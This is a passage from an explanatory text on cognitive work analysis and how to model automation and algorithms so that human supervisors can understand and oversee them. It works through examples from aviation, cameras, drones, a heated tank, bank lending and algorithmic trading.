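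Half of them would have accepted the AI's treatment for the infection without re-evaluating it. They were more cautious about the anxiety case, where some thought the AI oversimplified the problem or moved too quickly to medication. They checked its summaries against their own judgement and tried to work out what its confidence scores meant. Mehri concludes that AI reinforced shortcuts in routine cases and added mental work in complex ones. The table suggests the division is slightly less clear, since six clinicians also left some of the analysis to the AI in the complex case.

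These numbers can't support much more than that. Mehri calls them approximate and inferred some shortcuts from what clinicians said about their usual practice. A change from four clinicians to six could easily be chance. Everyone saw the cases in the same order and used the ordinary record first, so they had already thought about the patient before seeing the AI version, which might itself encourage shortcuts. They were also reacting to a mock-up, not a tool they had used for months. Some shortcuts, such as ignoring an unreliable test, may be right, and the study couldn't show whether any led to worse treatment because the patients were invented.

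Another difficulty with the coding is that the thesis first describes a shunt as linking two states of knowledge and a leap as linking two processing steps, then adopts the definitions given above. Mehri also treated the clinician's reasoning as the system that the ladder describes, with the AI as an outside influence on it. This suits a study of clinicians, but it departs from the approach of Naikar and colleagues, in which a machine can perform any of the steps. A ladder for the whole consultation could have marked the summary and the first treatment proposal as the AI's work.

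### Two routes to the same result

Strategies analysis, the third phase, describes how a person or machine could carry out each step. Naikar's 2010 report compares two strategies for choosing a course of action. One is what the psychologist Gary Klein called recognition-primed decision making. He and his colleagues conducted more than 150 interviews with experienced decision makers, including fire commanders, tank platoon leaders and design engineers. These people rarely compared options side by side. They recognised a situation as typical, thought of the usual response and, if in doubt, imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they changed the plan or turned to another.

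A credit officer using this strategy might recognise the farmer as similar to earlier borrowers and think of yearly payments. She would then imagine the coming year, notice that the first payment was due before the harvest, and postpone it by two months. Another officer might write down three possible loans and compare their expected losses, cost to the farmer and delay in repayment. Both could end up with the same contract, and their work would reach the same state on the ladder.

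Recognition fails when a case looks typical but isn't. Comparing options takes longer, and the officer can still leave out the best option or an important criterion. Klein considered analytical strategies necessary when the task is unfamiliar, when there is time, when people disagree about the situation, or when someone has to justify the decision. An officer who normally relies on recognition may therefore need to compare options before she signs a refusal.

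The analyst lists every workable strategy, including those that people avoid because they take too much effort. A computer may make such a strategy practical. For example, a program could work through the farmer's cash flow under 500 possible harvests, which an officer could hardly do. A supervisor can also use the list to see what she can fall back on if the scoring model fails. Rasmussen and Vicente suggested drawing strategies as information flow maps that cover both people and machines. Other researchers have proposed further tools, and Naikar and colleagues regard this work as unfinished.

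### Who can do what, and in which situations

In the fourth phase, social organisation and cooperation analysis, analysts consider for the first time who could do the work. They traditionally reuse the earlier diagrams and mark the parts that each person or machine can take on. One of these diagrams is the contextual activity template, a grid that plots the functions of the work against the situations in which they arise. Naikar and Elix list it as a tool of the second phase because the basic version shows only which functions can occur in which situations. Analysts can add the names of the actors in the fourth phase.

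A small version for the bank might look like this:

| Function | Routine application | Application during a payment holiday | Appeal against a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the risk of default | Scoring model, officer | Officer | Second officer |
| Checking declared income | Payroll database, officer | Payroll database, officer | Second officer |
| Explaining the decision | Officer | Officer | Second officer |

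The scoring model is absent from the middle column because payment records are a poor guide during a payment holiday. It is absent from the last column because, in this example, the bank's rules require a new person to judge the case afresh. A list of the model's functions without the situations would not show either limit.

The template's weakness is that somebody has to name the situations in advance. If nobody had thought of a payment holiday, the grid would have no column for it, and the officer might assume that the model's usual role still applied.

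### Skills, rules and knowledge

The fifth phase, worker competencies analysis, mainly uses Rasmussen's division of behaviour into three categories. Skill-based behaviour is smooth and automatic, such as steering a car along a familiar road. Rule-based behaviour applies a known response to a familiar sign, such as braking at a red light. Knowledge-based behaviour involves reasoning from an understanding of the situation when no known response fits, such as working out another way across a river when a bridge is closed.

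The decision ladder can show skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour. Skill-based behaviour runs directly from activation to execution, rule-based behaviour takes the shortcuts across the middle, and knowledge-based behaviour follows the whole ladder. The same person may switch between them within one task. According to Naikar, people are more efficient at skill-based and rule-based behaviour and prefer them, so a support system should let people work that way while helping them when they suddenly have to reason from scratch.

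Thomas Sheridan, who helped develop the idea of supervisory control, suggested in 2017 that the same three categories fit automation. In *Informing Autonomous System Design*, Cummings (2018) relates the categories to expertise and uncertainty, to help designers consider which functions to give to an autonomous system. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) make the comparison in detail. They class continuous control, such as an autopilot's, as skill-based, and software that checks for certain conditions and then starts a set action as rule-based.

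Their example of a rule is MCAS, software that Boeing added to the 737 MAX to push the nose down when the aircraft was close to a stall. The original version trimmed the nose down for 8.5 seconds if a sensor showed the wing at too steep an angle to the airflow, the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. It repeated this for as long as all three conditions held.

In the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, the sensor indicated a stall from the start of the flight, although the aircraft was accelerating and climbing normally. A person who saw that signal and knew what the rule was for could have concluded that the sensor had failed. MCAS had no way to reach that conclusion. Boeing's revised version still follows a rule, but a better one that also requires the aircraft's two sensors to agree within 5.5 degrees and prevents a second activation during the same event.

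Van Paassen and colleagues concluded that the automation of the time worked only at the skill and rule levels, so people had to supply the knowledge-based control. This is no longer true of AI in general. AI agents now plan and carry out long tasks without being given a procedure, which is at least partly knowledge-based behaviour in Rasmussen's sense.

The categories can still help a supervisor decide what to check if she applies them to one function at a time. With a fixed rule such as the bank's cut-off, she should check whether its conditions still mean what the designers assumed. With an agent that makes its own plans, she also has to check whether it has the right goal and an accurate picture of the situation. For this reason, Naikar and colleagues propose renaming the phase "actor competencies analysis", so that designers consider what both people and machines need in order to work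 together.

### Should designers fix who does what?

Engineers have long divided work between people and machines by asking which are better at it. A well-known list of the strengths of each dates from 1951. Later researchers developed a ten-level scale of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. Experiments based on the scale have shown, for example, that people who only monitor a machine have trouble detecting and understanding its failures.

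Naikar and colleagues argue that these models leave out too much. Most of them describe one person, one machine and one narrow task, but an emergency service or a military operation involves many people and machines whose tasks affect one another. The models also treat each job as belonging to either the person or the machine. At the middle levels of the scale, a person approves or vetoes the machine's proposal, but expert Go and chess players have sometimes been unable to tell whether a computer's move was brilliant or a mistake. At the higher levels, the machine acts alone, which is risky if it can fail in unexpected ways.

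In a study of military transport scheduling, Roth and colleagues found that changing circumstances usually made the machine's options obsolete. Planners considered a wider range of solutions when they could adjust the machine's assumptions and add their own options. In this case, the planners and the machine shared the task of producing options.

An invented example from ambulance dispatch shows what Naikar and colleagues want instead. One caller has a broken leg and another is having a heart attack. The software sends the nearest ambulance with first-aid staff to the first caller, and the nearest one whose staff can perform cardiopulmonary resuscitation to the second. The dispatcher notices that the first ambulance is closer to the heart attack. Because it is a quiet day, she sends both ambulances to the heart attack, so that the first-aid crew can give what help it can until the other arrives.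 On a busy day she might leave the software's plan alone. In a major accident, the dispatchers might handle the burns victims themselves while the software kept assigning ambulances to ordinary calls.

Field studies support the idea that human teams reorganise themselves in this way. Naikar and Elix describe research by Rochlin and colleagues on US Navy aircraft carriers, which have a strict formal hierarchy. During complex operations, lower-ranking sailors with the right information made critical decisions without waiting for approval, and roles shifted without a plan. In surgical teams, an anaesthetist might help the scrub nurse when the nurse who normally fetched things was busy.

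To design for such changes, Naikar and Elix propose a diagram of work organisation possibilities, which shows the work each actor can take on without fixing who does what on a given day. The analyst applies six criteria to the work demands identified in the earlier phases: compliance with rules, safety and reliability, access to information and controls, coordination, competence, and workload. She keeps only the limits that hold in every situation. Workload and coordination rarely set such limits, because people will accept a heavy load or a lot of talking in an emergency.

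Naikar and Elix tried this on a future maritime surveillance aircraft for the Royal Australian Air Force. Regulations require the captain to be one of the flying crew, so only the flying crew can do work that needs the captain's authority, such as arming weapons. For safety, two people must share responsibility for flying, although one could manage it. Only four stations have a window, so only people there can look for targets by eye. Operators at any of six workstations can control the main sensors or command the mission.

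The number of possible arrangements grows quickly. If n actors can do a task alone or in any combination, there are 2ⁿ − 1 ways to staff it. The two members of the flying crew can therefore staff the lookout in three ways, or 15 if one person at each observer station can help. The numbers for separate tasks multiply, so 23 independent tasks with 15 ways each would give about 10²⁷ arrangements. Naikar and Elix's rough count for the aircraft was of that order.

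Nobody could test every arrangement, which is one of the better arguments for fixed assignment. If a particular person always does a task with a particular machine, testers can try that pairing under many conditions and record where it fails. Naikar and Elix reply that designers don't need to examine every arrangement, because each station only has to support all the work that someone there could take on. This reply works better for designing the stations than for testing the whole system. Two actors may both be able to do a job and still fail when one hands it over to the other, and Naikar and Elix accept that nobody can specify all the interactions between actors in advance.

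Fixed assignment also makes responsibility clearer. If either the officer or the scoring model may check a declared income, the officer could skip the check, assuming the model has done it. After a wrongful refusal, the bank would then have to work out who had done what. Training is also simpler under fixed assignment, because people need to stay competent only in the work they regularly do.

Flexibility would sometimes bring little benefit. Van Paassen and colleagues accept giving a task entirely to a machine if failure would do little harm, or if the machine is very reliable and works in a closed setting, where designers can define and measure its interactions with the outside world. An aircraft engine's digital controller meets the second condition. It keeps the engine within its limits so reliably that pilots could not make the flight safer by controlling the engine by hand. Road traffic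 is far more open, so a designer who fixes the division of work there has to foresee many more situations.

The evidence for the flexible approach comes mainly from human teams, whose members can overhear one another and notice when a colleague is struggling, so it may not carry over to teams that include AI. Naikar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that cognitive work analysis can be used to design self-organising systems of people and AI, and that researchers still have to work out how the two would communicate. Modelling a whole operation also takes far more effort than modelling one person with one machine. Naikar's team suspects that a coarser analysis might be enough, because the details of their earlier aircraft study seemed to affect the final design less than the overall picture did.

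The two positions overlap more than they appear to. The diagram of work organisation possibilities already fixes an assignment wherever a law or safety requirement demands it. Naikar and Elix leave the choice between the remaining arrangements to people, arguing that only people can take ownership of a problem. A bank could do the same by requiring an officer to sign every refusal, while letting the model, the officer or a colleague estimate the risk. It would need to record the source of each estimate so that an applicant who appeals can find out whose judgement he is disputing.

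## Should an algorithm be modelled as a component or as a system of its own?

Work domain analysis describes a field of activity before anyone decides who or what will act on it. An algorithm is hard to place in such a description. The bank's scoring model is equipment, like the payroll database, but it also does part of the work, like the credit officer. An analyst can include it as a resource in the model of lending or draw a separate model for it. If a system has several layers of automation, she can also draw a stack of models, in which the automation on one layer becomes part of the work domain for the next. Her choice affects what a supervisor can find out, because designers base displays and manuals on the model and are unlikely to include a purpose or principle that it omits.

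### One more piece of equipment

Rasmussen treated automation as equipment. In his 1986 examples, which include a washing machine, a factory and a computer, automation appears at the two lowest levels of the abstraction hierarchy, physical function and physical form. Vicente's 1999 definition of the work domain excluded both automation and the human operator. Analysts then typically dealt with automation in the second phase, when they drew a decision ladder.

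*Ecological Automation Design, Extending Work Domain Analysis* (Amelink, 2010, doctoral thesis, Delft University of Technology) argues against leaving all automation out of the work domain model. For example, a modern car engine includes a computer that controls fuel injection. An engineer designing a cruise control has to work with the engine as it behaves with that computer, so the computer belongs in her model. Amelink calls this fixed automation. Automation that the project has yet to design stays outside the model, as does the human operator.

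An entry at the lower levels is usually enough for fixed automation that works reliably. Few drivers, for example, need to know the purpose of the fuel-injection computer separately from the engine's. Such an entry leaves out too much when the automation works towards a target that can differ from the purpose of the whole system, or when it depends on conditions that the supervisor cannot see.

An accident cited at the start of Amelink's thesis illustrates the danger. In February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed on its approach to Amsterdam after its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, had failed. The autothrottle, which sets engine power, relied on that altimeter and reduced power as it would just before touchdown. The Dutch Safety Board found that the crew had no information about how the altimeter's failure affected the autothrottle. The only cockpit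 indication that referred to the autothrottle's incorrect mode was the word "RETARD" on the main flight displays.

A model could correctly list the altimeter as a means of measuring height and the autothrottle as a means of controlling speed without showing how the two are connected. They are connected by a function inside the automation that cuts power when the aircraft is about to land.

### A second hierarchy for the automation

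The proposal to give automation its own hierarchy came from *Lessons From a Comparison of Work Domain Models* (Burns, Bisantz and Roth, 2004), which compared two independently developed models of military command and control. An earlier conference paper, *Validating Methods in Cognitive Engineering*, identifies the two systems as naval combat vessels and explains that the researchers who compared the models had also built them, over similar periods.

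This is close to the direct test of reliability that the abstraction hierarchy needs, although the ships were similar rather than identical. The models shared much of their content, including the types of entries. Some differences arose because one analysis was broader or more detailed. Others came from choices the method leaves open, such as how to treat sensors, how far to integrate the model and how to represent certain abstract constraints. The agreement is encouraging, but the modellers were specialists in the method, and less experienced analysts might agree less.

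Sensors show why the choice is difficult. An officer directing a ship uses radar to detect other vessels and may need to know only its range and accuracy. The radar operator also has to understand why the radar has lost a target and what else it could do. Burns and colleagues suggested drawing one hierarchy for the system under control and another for its automation, which might help designers specify what the people monitoring the automation need to know. They expected analysts to draw the second after somebody had decided how much to automate.

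Mazaeva and Bisantz used the dual-model approach to describe a digital single-lens reflex camera with two hierarchies in *On the representation of automation using a work domain analysis*. One hierarchy contains the parts of the camera that a person or the automation can control. The other contains the automatic systems that move those parts and set the exposure. Links connect the levels of the two hierarchies.

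A simplified pair of hierarchies for exposure shows what the second one adds. At the abstract function level of the camera's hierarchy, the light reaching the sensor depends on the size of the lens opening and how long the shutter stays open. An opening of f/8 for 1/125 of a second lets in practically the same amount of light as f/5.6, which has twice the area, for 1/250. The photographer can therefore choose the first setting to get more of the scene in focus or the second to reduce blur from movement.

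The hierarchy for a basic automatic exposure system has a different purpose at the top, which is to give every picture a standard average brightness. Its functions are measuring the light, calculating a setting and moving the parts. Suppose the photographer's picture of a snowfield comes out grey, even though the opening and shutter worked perfectly. The camera's hierarchy doesn't explain this, but the automation's hierarchy does, because snow is much brighter than an average scene and giving it a standard average brightness makes it grey. She can correct the picture by setting the camera to let in more light than it would automatically.

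Mazaeva and Bisantz also drew three connected decision ladders, for the photographer, the automation and the designer. The ladders show how automatic steps alternate with the user's. For the snowfield, the photographer would point the camera, the automation would measure and set the exposure, and the photographer would check the result. The hierarchies instead show which parts of the automation exercise control and what purposes they serve. Mazaeva and Bisantz conclude that users need the information in the hierarchies, which a control task analysis alone would not normally provide.

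The models support the claim that the information is different, but comparing diagrams cannot show whether photographers need it. A trial could test whether people who had seen the second hierarchy corrected the grey snow sooner.

The camera was also a convenient case because its manufacturer had already decided which functions to automate. If the division of work changes from hour to hour, two separate hierarchies are harder to maintain than a single base model with the automated functions shaded, as in the layering approach.

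Lind, who criticised the abstraction hierarchy's levels as vague, also argued for two closely coupled hierarchies, one for an industrial process and one for its control. According to Amelink, Lind added that this works only if the analyst correctly identifies the boundary between the process and the control system. That boundary can be hard to identify even in a camera. The motor that turns the focusing ring is a moving part of the lens, but it's there only because the focusing is automatic.

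### Whose decisions are in the machine?

The separate ladders go back to *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems* (Rasmussen and Goodstein, 1987), which described the control of a hazardous plant as the joint work of its designers, operators and computer. The designers still take part long after they leave, because their decisions are built into the automatic system and the operators' training. Rasmussen and Goodstein made a copy of the decision ladder for each party and used the copies to examine two ways of dividing the work.

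In one arrangement, designers and operators have different goals. The designers protect the plant with an automatic shutdown, while the operators keep production going without crossing the limits that trigger it. Neither side would need to know the other's reasoning if the designers trusted the shutdown to work unsupervised, but they rarely do, so they instruct the operators to check that it works and to intervene if it doesn't. An operator then has to judge when to override a safety system, and to do that she needs to know why the designers made it as they did.

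In the other arrangement, the parties share a task but carry out different steps. The operators diagnose a fault, then look up what the designers decided should happen in that type of event, such as a small or a large loss of coolant. But real events vary more than the designers' categories, and some of the equipment may be out of service for maintenance. Rasmussen and Goodstein therefore wanted operators to treat the instructions as recommendations, and to know the assumptions behind them so that they could adapt the instructions safely.

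The missing information is similar in both arrangements. Engineering manuals usually explain how the equipment produces the plant's behaviour, which corresponds to reading the abstraction hierarchy upwards. They seldom explain why the designers chose that equipment for that purpose. Rasmussen and Goodstein report that the answers often have to come from the minutes of old project meetings, because the person who knew them has moved to another job. Operators of a small system can learn the reasons from experience, but in a large system some protective functions exist for events that no operator on the site has ever seen.

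Rasmussen and Goodstein wanted designers to stop adding ready-made diagnoses to the computer, since these tend to be trivial in common situations and wrong in rare ones. The computer would instead use the designers' models of the plant to check live measurements against the mass and energy balances. It would report where a balance failed without recommending an action, and the operators would set the priorities. Rasmussen and Goodstein accepted that some events develop too quickly for this and that real systems would have to combine several approaches. They based their argument on general experience of industrial plants and did not test the proposal with operators.

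### One hierarchy for each level of control

Amelink tried to fit a complicated automatic flight control system, the Total Energy Control System (TECS), into a single hierarchy. The engineer Lambregts developed TECS in the late 1970s and early 1980s. In conventional aircraft of the time, one automatic system controlled speed with the engines, and a separate one controlled height with the elevator, a movable surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose. The two interfered with each other because raising the nose slowed the aircraft, and the speed system added power only after the aircraft had slowed.

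Lambregts designed TECS around the aircraft's total energy:

E = mgh + ½mV²

Here m is the aircraft's mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, h its height and V its speed. Engine power changes the total, while the elevator mainly exchanges height for speed. Dividing the rate of change of E by the aircraft's weight and speed gives a simpler quantity:

energy rate = γ + a/g

The climb angle γ is in radians, and a is the acceleration along the flight path. Suppose the pilot wants to climb more steeply by 0.03 radians, or about 1.7°, at the same speed. The energy rate must rise by 0.03, so TECS increases the thrust and uses the elevator to direct the extra energy into height. If the pilot also wants to slow down at 0.03 g, the two changes in energy rate cancel out, and TECS can achieve both by raising the nose.

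Amelink's first model had the purposes of TECS at the top, its organising principles in the middle and its control diagram at the bottom. Energy management was only one of the principles. Others kept the control loops stable, limited manoeuvres for passenger comfort, and helped the aircraft obey the air traffic speed limit of 250 knots below 10,000 feet. Many settings in the diagram served several principles, and Amelink left out some links because the figure was too crowded. Grouping the parts differently made the energy principle stand out, but the other principles disappeared.

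The clutter arose because TECS solves several control problems, each of which depends on the solution to another. Amelink separated them into five "levels of control sophistication" and drew a small abstraction hierarchy for each.

| Level of control | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Coordination logic | Speed protection, and priority for speed or flight path when thrust is at its limit |
| Flight control modes | Settings the pilot can choose, such as holding an altitude |
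| Control independent of aircraft type | Conversion of speed and path commands into energy commands |
| Control specific to the aircraft | Conversion of energy commands into thrust and elevator movement |
| Aircraft | Flight, within the limits of the airframe and engines |

In Amelink's abstraction-sophistication analysis, each level as a whole provides a function that the level above can use. The method extends the idea behind the dual-model approach, since an analyst can draw a hierarchy for each control problem.

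When a pilot tells the aircraft to descend and slow down at the same time, it may almost stop descending. This happens because the coordination logic in TECS gives slowing down full priority on a descent when the engines are at minimum thrust, so that the aircraft can meet the 250-knot limit. On a climb at maximum thrust, it divides the available energy equally between gaining speed and gaining height. A pilot could in principle find these rules in the single hierarchy too, but she would have to pick them out from principles that concern unrelated problems.

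The levels depend on each other even though they have separate hierarchies. The settings on all of them have to match for the energy principle to work, so an engineer who changes one has to consider the whole system. Amelink also takes the success of TECS as support for analysing a work domain before automating it. NASA tested the system on a modified Boeing 737 in the 1980s, and the pilots reacted favourably. However, Lambregts had designed it from the physics of flight without an abstraction hierarchy, so the flight tests are not evidence for Amelink's models.

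The TECS analysis also showed a general limit of abstraction hierarchies. A link in the model shows that the control diagram achieves the energy principle, but a reader has to understand control engineering to see how. If an engineer changes the diagram, the link stays in the model whether or not it is still true. Amelink concludes that an abstraction hierarchy can structure knowledge about a work domain but cannot model the knowledge itself.

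Bisantz and Vicente's program could reason about faults in a simulated plant only because someone had supplied the relations between the plant's quantities as well as the links between their names. Most published hierarchies contain only names and links. A supervisor should therefore read each link as a claim by the analyst, and ask whether anyone has checked it since the last software update.

### A small drone and a racing crew

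Amelink next used the method during the design of SmartUAV, a system for controlling several small drones from a laptop. More than ten people worked on it over more than four years. The model had six levels: flight, flight control, avoiding obstacles, navigation, missions and joint missions. The same building could appear on one level as an obstacle to avoid and on another as a target to photograph.

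The team used the levels to decide where obstacle avoidance would fit before it had the software. It defined a way to send the flight controller a stream of nearby points to fly through, so that it could add obstacle avoidance later without patching the navigation system. However, the team attached camera commands to points on the flight plan, which mixed the mission with navigation. Amelink identified this as a departure from the method.

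Amelink also criticised the drone analysis for concentrating on the new automation without first describing what it would act on. The thesis recommends that, at each level, the analyst describe what the system can already do and what limits it before designing the function to add. For obstacle avoidance, this means describing how tightly the drone can turn before choosing a method of planning its path. Amelink could not show that the approach had made the drone less complex, and the thesis does not test the method experimentally.

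The last case, sailboat racing, involved no automation. Its levels included boat handling, boat speed, tactics and strategy. A tactician may see an advantage in tacking, which means turning the bow through the wind to sail on the other side of it. But a clumsy tack slows the boat, so she has to consider the crew's skill as a constraint, just as she does the wind.

Work domain analysis is supposed to exclude people, but Amelink's finding suggests that how this rule applies depends on whose work the analysis describes. The head of a bank's lending department supervises officers who use a scoring model, so the officers and the model belong in her work domain. An officer's work domain includes the model but not the officer. Automation can depend on people in the same way. For example, a car's navigation system can only get its passengers to their destination if the driver follows the route.

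### A representation that people and automation share

Amelink's broader aim was for the operator and the automation to work from the same description of the domain. The argument for this is based on an example from Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence. An ant's path across a beach looks complicated, but most of the complication comes from the beach's uneven surface. An observer who can see the bumps and knows where the ant is going can understand the path without knowing anything about the ant's nervous system.

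By the same reasoning, an operator could understand and predict an automatic system from its goals and the constraints it works within, without following its calculations, which are often too fast or too numerous to check. Amelink calls the common description a shared domain representation. Designers would base it on the constraints of the work domain, add as few constraints as possible through the automation, and make any added ones visible.

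The drone shows how difficult this can be. Its path-planning program divided the area into a grid, gave each square a cost and allowed movement in only eight directions. A person looking at the same area sees buildings and open ground. Amelink accepted that limited computing power made some difference unavoidable, and suggested letting the operator change the costs on the grid. She could then keep the drone away from a playground, for example, without altering the program, but she would first have to learn how the grid represented the playground.

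The argument also assumes that the automation works properly. If a programming error sends the drone towards a wall, the operator cannot explain its path by looking at the buildings. She can still see that the drone is about to break a constraint, which may be enough for her to take over. But she would need a description of the automation itself to find the error.

### Three models of one water tank

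The heated tank from the earlier example is a simple case for comparing the three ways of modelling automation. Water enters at 10 °C, users draw off 5 kg/s at 40 °C, and the heater needs about 627 kW. Now suppose an automatic controller reads a thermometer in the tank and adjusts the heater, which can supply up to 800 kW. The operator still controls the flow.

If the analyst treats the controller as a component, she adds it at the level of physical function as a device that sets the heater between 0 and 800 kW, and adds its location and wiring at the level of physical form. The operator can then see that the controller serves the function of heating and look up where it is, but not see its target or which measurement it relies on.

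Those omissions matter if the thermometer starts to read 2 °C too high. Without the controller, the heater would stay at 627 kW, the water would stay at 40 °C and the display would show 42 °C, so the operator would notice a change. With the controller, the power drops until the thermometer reads 40 °C, so the display looks normal even though the water is at 38 °C.

The heater now draws about 585 kW, about 42 kW less than an operator checking the energy balance would expect. If the model includes the controller only as a component, she may well suspect the inflow meter or a leak before the tank, as in the earlier example, because she has no particular reason to doubt a steady temperature.

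A separate hierarchy for the controller would give her that reason. The controller's purpose is to keep the *measured* temperature at 40 °C, and its functions are measuring, comparing and adjusting. The link from measuring to the thermometer shows that a wrong reading leads to the wrong water temperature. She should also know why the target is 40 °C before changing it, since it might be a safety limit or only what users prefer. A decision ladder for the designer could show this.

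The dual model is less convenient for questions about the tank and controller working together. For example, to work out whether the system can supply hot water to another building, the operator has to combine the heater's limit from one hierarchy with the energy balance from the other.

In a nested model, the first level contains the tank with a heater that someone sets by hand, and the second adds the controller. At the third level, where the operator plans the supply, the tank and controller together are a source of water at 40 °C, up to a maximum flow. With 800 kW available, that maximum is about 6.4 kg/s. If the feedwater cools to 4 °C in winter, the maximum falls to about 5.3 kg/s. The operator can therefore see that she could supply another 1 kg/s in summer but not in winter. The model also shows that she would have to take over the work on the first level if the controller failed.

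The disadvantage is that the third level is accurate only if the lower levels work as intended. An operator who looks only at the maximum flow will promise water at 40 °C even while the faulty thermometer is keeping it at 38 °C. She has to check the second level to find out why.

| Model | Question it answers well | Question it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Controller as a component | Which equipment heats the water, and within what limits? | What does the controller measure, and what is its target? |
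| Separate hierarchies | Why could the water be too cold when the display reads 40 °C? | How much hot water can the tank and controller supply together? |
| Nested hierarchies | How much can they supply, and what must the operator do if the controller fails? | Is the controller doing what the higher level assumes? |

For a tank this small, an analyst could reasonably draw the controller as a component and add a note about the thermometer. A separate hierarchy is worth the extra work when the supervisor may have to diagnose or override the automation, and nested hierarchies are worth it when one automatic function relies on another. All three diagrams stay the same when the operator switches the heater to manual, so the next shift cannot use them to find out who is controlling the temperature.

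## How can one model show which functions an algorithm has taken over?

An analyst can draw a model of the water tank once and shade the functions the controller performs. When the operator switches the heater to manual, the analyst removes the shading from "heating" so the next shift can see who is controlling the temperature. Li and Burns call this the layering approach. The analyst starts with a base model of the work without the automation, then adds a layer that assigns each function to a person or to the automation. Li and Burns developed it for financial trading, where one program might only send orders and another might run a whole strategy, although both deal with the same market under the same laws.

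### A base model of trading

Li and Burns modelled two ways of trading. In basket trading, a trader buys or sells several financial products at the same time to hold them in fixed proportions. Software helps her choose the products and prepare the orders, but she typically runs it only a few times a day. In trend-following trading, an algorithm calculates indicators from live prices and places orders by itself whenever the indicators meet a set condition.

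The scenarios came mainly from published descriptions and conversations with experts, and the trend-following system is hypothetical. Trading firms guard their methods closely, which severely limited direct observation of professional traders. The researchers therefore asked staff traders at Quantica Trading, a Canadian software company, about details missing from the published descriptions. Li had worked with the company's traders to redesign a trading platform.

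Li and Burns derived one base model from two scenarios by removing whatever belonged to only one of them, such as the basket of orders and the trend-following indicators. The model has the usual five levels. Its functional purposes are to make profit at the highest possible rate and to respect the law and the constraints of the market. These purposes can conflict. For example, spoofing, or creating a false impression of supply or demand, can be profitable but is illegal.

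The abstract function level contains principles for making decisions: supply and demand, ethics, and the balance between gains and losses. One trader might spread her money over many shares to protect herself against sudden price changes, while another accepts more risk in the hope of more profit. The level also contains the constraints of the market, which are the flow of capital, the flow of market information, and laws and regulations. The flow of capital resembles the tank's mass balance. If a trader buys 600 shares at $21, her account should fall by $12,600 plus commission, and any other amount needs an explanation.

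The generalised functions are buying, selling, obtaining market information and planning strategies. Physical function covers the exchange, buyers and sellers, securities, orders, intermediaries such as brokers, and the trader's account and position (what she currently holds). Physical form covers costs, times, prices, volumes, and the state of the market and the position. These entries stretch the definition of physical form, which normally covers things like appearance and location, but they are useful to a trader, who can read many of them on her screen.

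The base model should leave out automation, but it can reasonably include the exchange, which is a computerised auction. The exchange is like the fuel-injection computer in Amelink's example of fixed automation, because the trader has to accept it as it is. The shading only needs to cover work that either the trader or the trading software could do.

### Shading the two scenarios

Li and Burns copied the base model twice and shaded each copy for one scenario. The table summarises the result.

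| Level | Basket trading | Trend-following trading |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Trader | Algorithm pursues profit; trader keeps the trading lawful |
| Abstract function | Trader | Algorithm balances gains and losses; trader handles ethics and regulation |
| Generalised function | Divided | Divided; algorithm chooses when to buy and sell |
| Physical function | Divided | Divided; trader is responsible for the position |
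| Physical form | Divided | Divided; algorithm handles prices, trader handles costs |

Basket trading and trend following differ mainly at the top levels of the model. A basket trader decides how much of each product to hold, and her software helps only with the lower levels. In trend following, the algorithm also pursues a purpose and applies a principle. The published descriptions did not cover compliance with the law, and Li and Burns assigned it to the trader on their experts' advice.

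A supervisor can learn most from the links between shaded and unshaded entries. In trend following, the trader is responsible for her position, but the position depends on prices that the algorithm handles. Li and Burns therefore suggest giving her extra graphics that show how the algorithm processes those prices. Profit and cost are also split between the algorithm and the trader. The algorithm has to track revenue over seconds or milliseconds, which no person could do, while the trader remains responsible for costs. If ten orders bring in $40 in total and each costs $5 in commission, the algorithm has met its revenue target but the trader has lost $10.

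Shading a purpose is more ambiguous than shading a function such as buying. The algorithm can trade for profit, but the trader or her firm chose that purpose and will bear any loss. Similarly, a bank's managers could shade "limiting losses" on a model of lending once their software refuses applicants automatically. A credit officer could see from the shading what the software does, but not who is accountable for a wrongful refusal.

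### Four stages of automation

Li and Burns shaded the decision ladder to show how far the algorithm goes in a particular task, which the hierarchy does not show. They first divided the ladder into the four stages of automation proposed by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. Acquisition automation collects and organises information, analysis automation interprets it, decision automation selects an action, and action automation carries it out. At the bank, software could collect payment records, estimate the risk of default, choose to refuse the loan and send the letter.

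| Stage | Steps on the ladder | Basket trading | Trend-following trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Activation, observation | Trader downloads past prices, and a script sorts them | A live feed delivers prices |
| Analysis | Identification | Software looks up shortlisted shares and prepares orders | Algorithm calculates its indicators |
| Decision | Interpretation, evaluation | Trader decides on every trade | Algorithm applies a fixed criterion |
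| Action | Task definition, planning, execution | Trader sets the details, and software sends the orders | Algorithm creates and sends orders in milliseconds |

Each stage can also have more or less automation. At the decision stage, for example, a program might list several possible trades, propose one for approval, or trade without asking. The degree of automation is higher when a program automates later stages or automates more within a stage. This degree is a ranking rather than a measurement, so some programs cannot be clearly ranked against each other. For example, a program that diagnoses the market completely but proposes nothing is not clearly more or less automated than one that diagnoses little but proposes trades. The trading scenarios are easy to rank because trend following has at least as much automation at every stage.

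Researchers disagree about the value of such scales. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to David Kaber, describe frameworks based on levels of automation as "abstractions suffering a crisis of confidence". If they are right, analysts should be wary of using the four stages to decide how much to automate, which is one of the uses Li and Burns propose. The criticism applies less to the shading itself, because an analyst could remove the boundaries between the stages and still mark who performs each step.

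### The trend-following rule

The example algorithm buys when a share meets two conditions. Its average price over the last 50 days must cross above its average over the last 200 days, and its relative strength index must be below 30. Traders usually calculate the index from the last 14 days:

relative strength index = 100 − 100 / (1 + G/L)

Here G is the average daily gain and L is the average daily loss, with every day counted in both. The index falls below 30 when G is less than about 43% of L. Traders take a reading below 30 as a sign that other people have sold too much.

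Suppose a share's 50-day average was $19.99 yesterday and its 200-day average was $20.00. Today's price is $21. In the 50-day average, it replaces a price of $18, which raises the average by $3/50, or six cents, to $20.05. In the 200-day average, it replaces a price of $19, which raises the average by only $2/200, or one cent, to $20.01. The 50-day average has now crossed above the 200-day average and is four cents higher.

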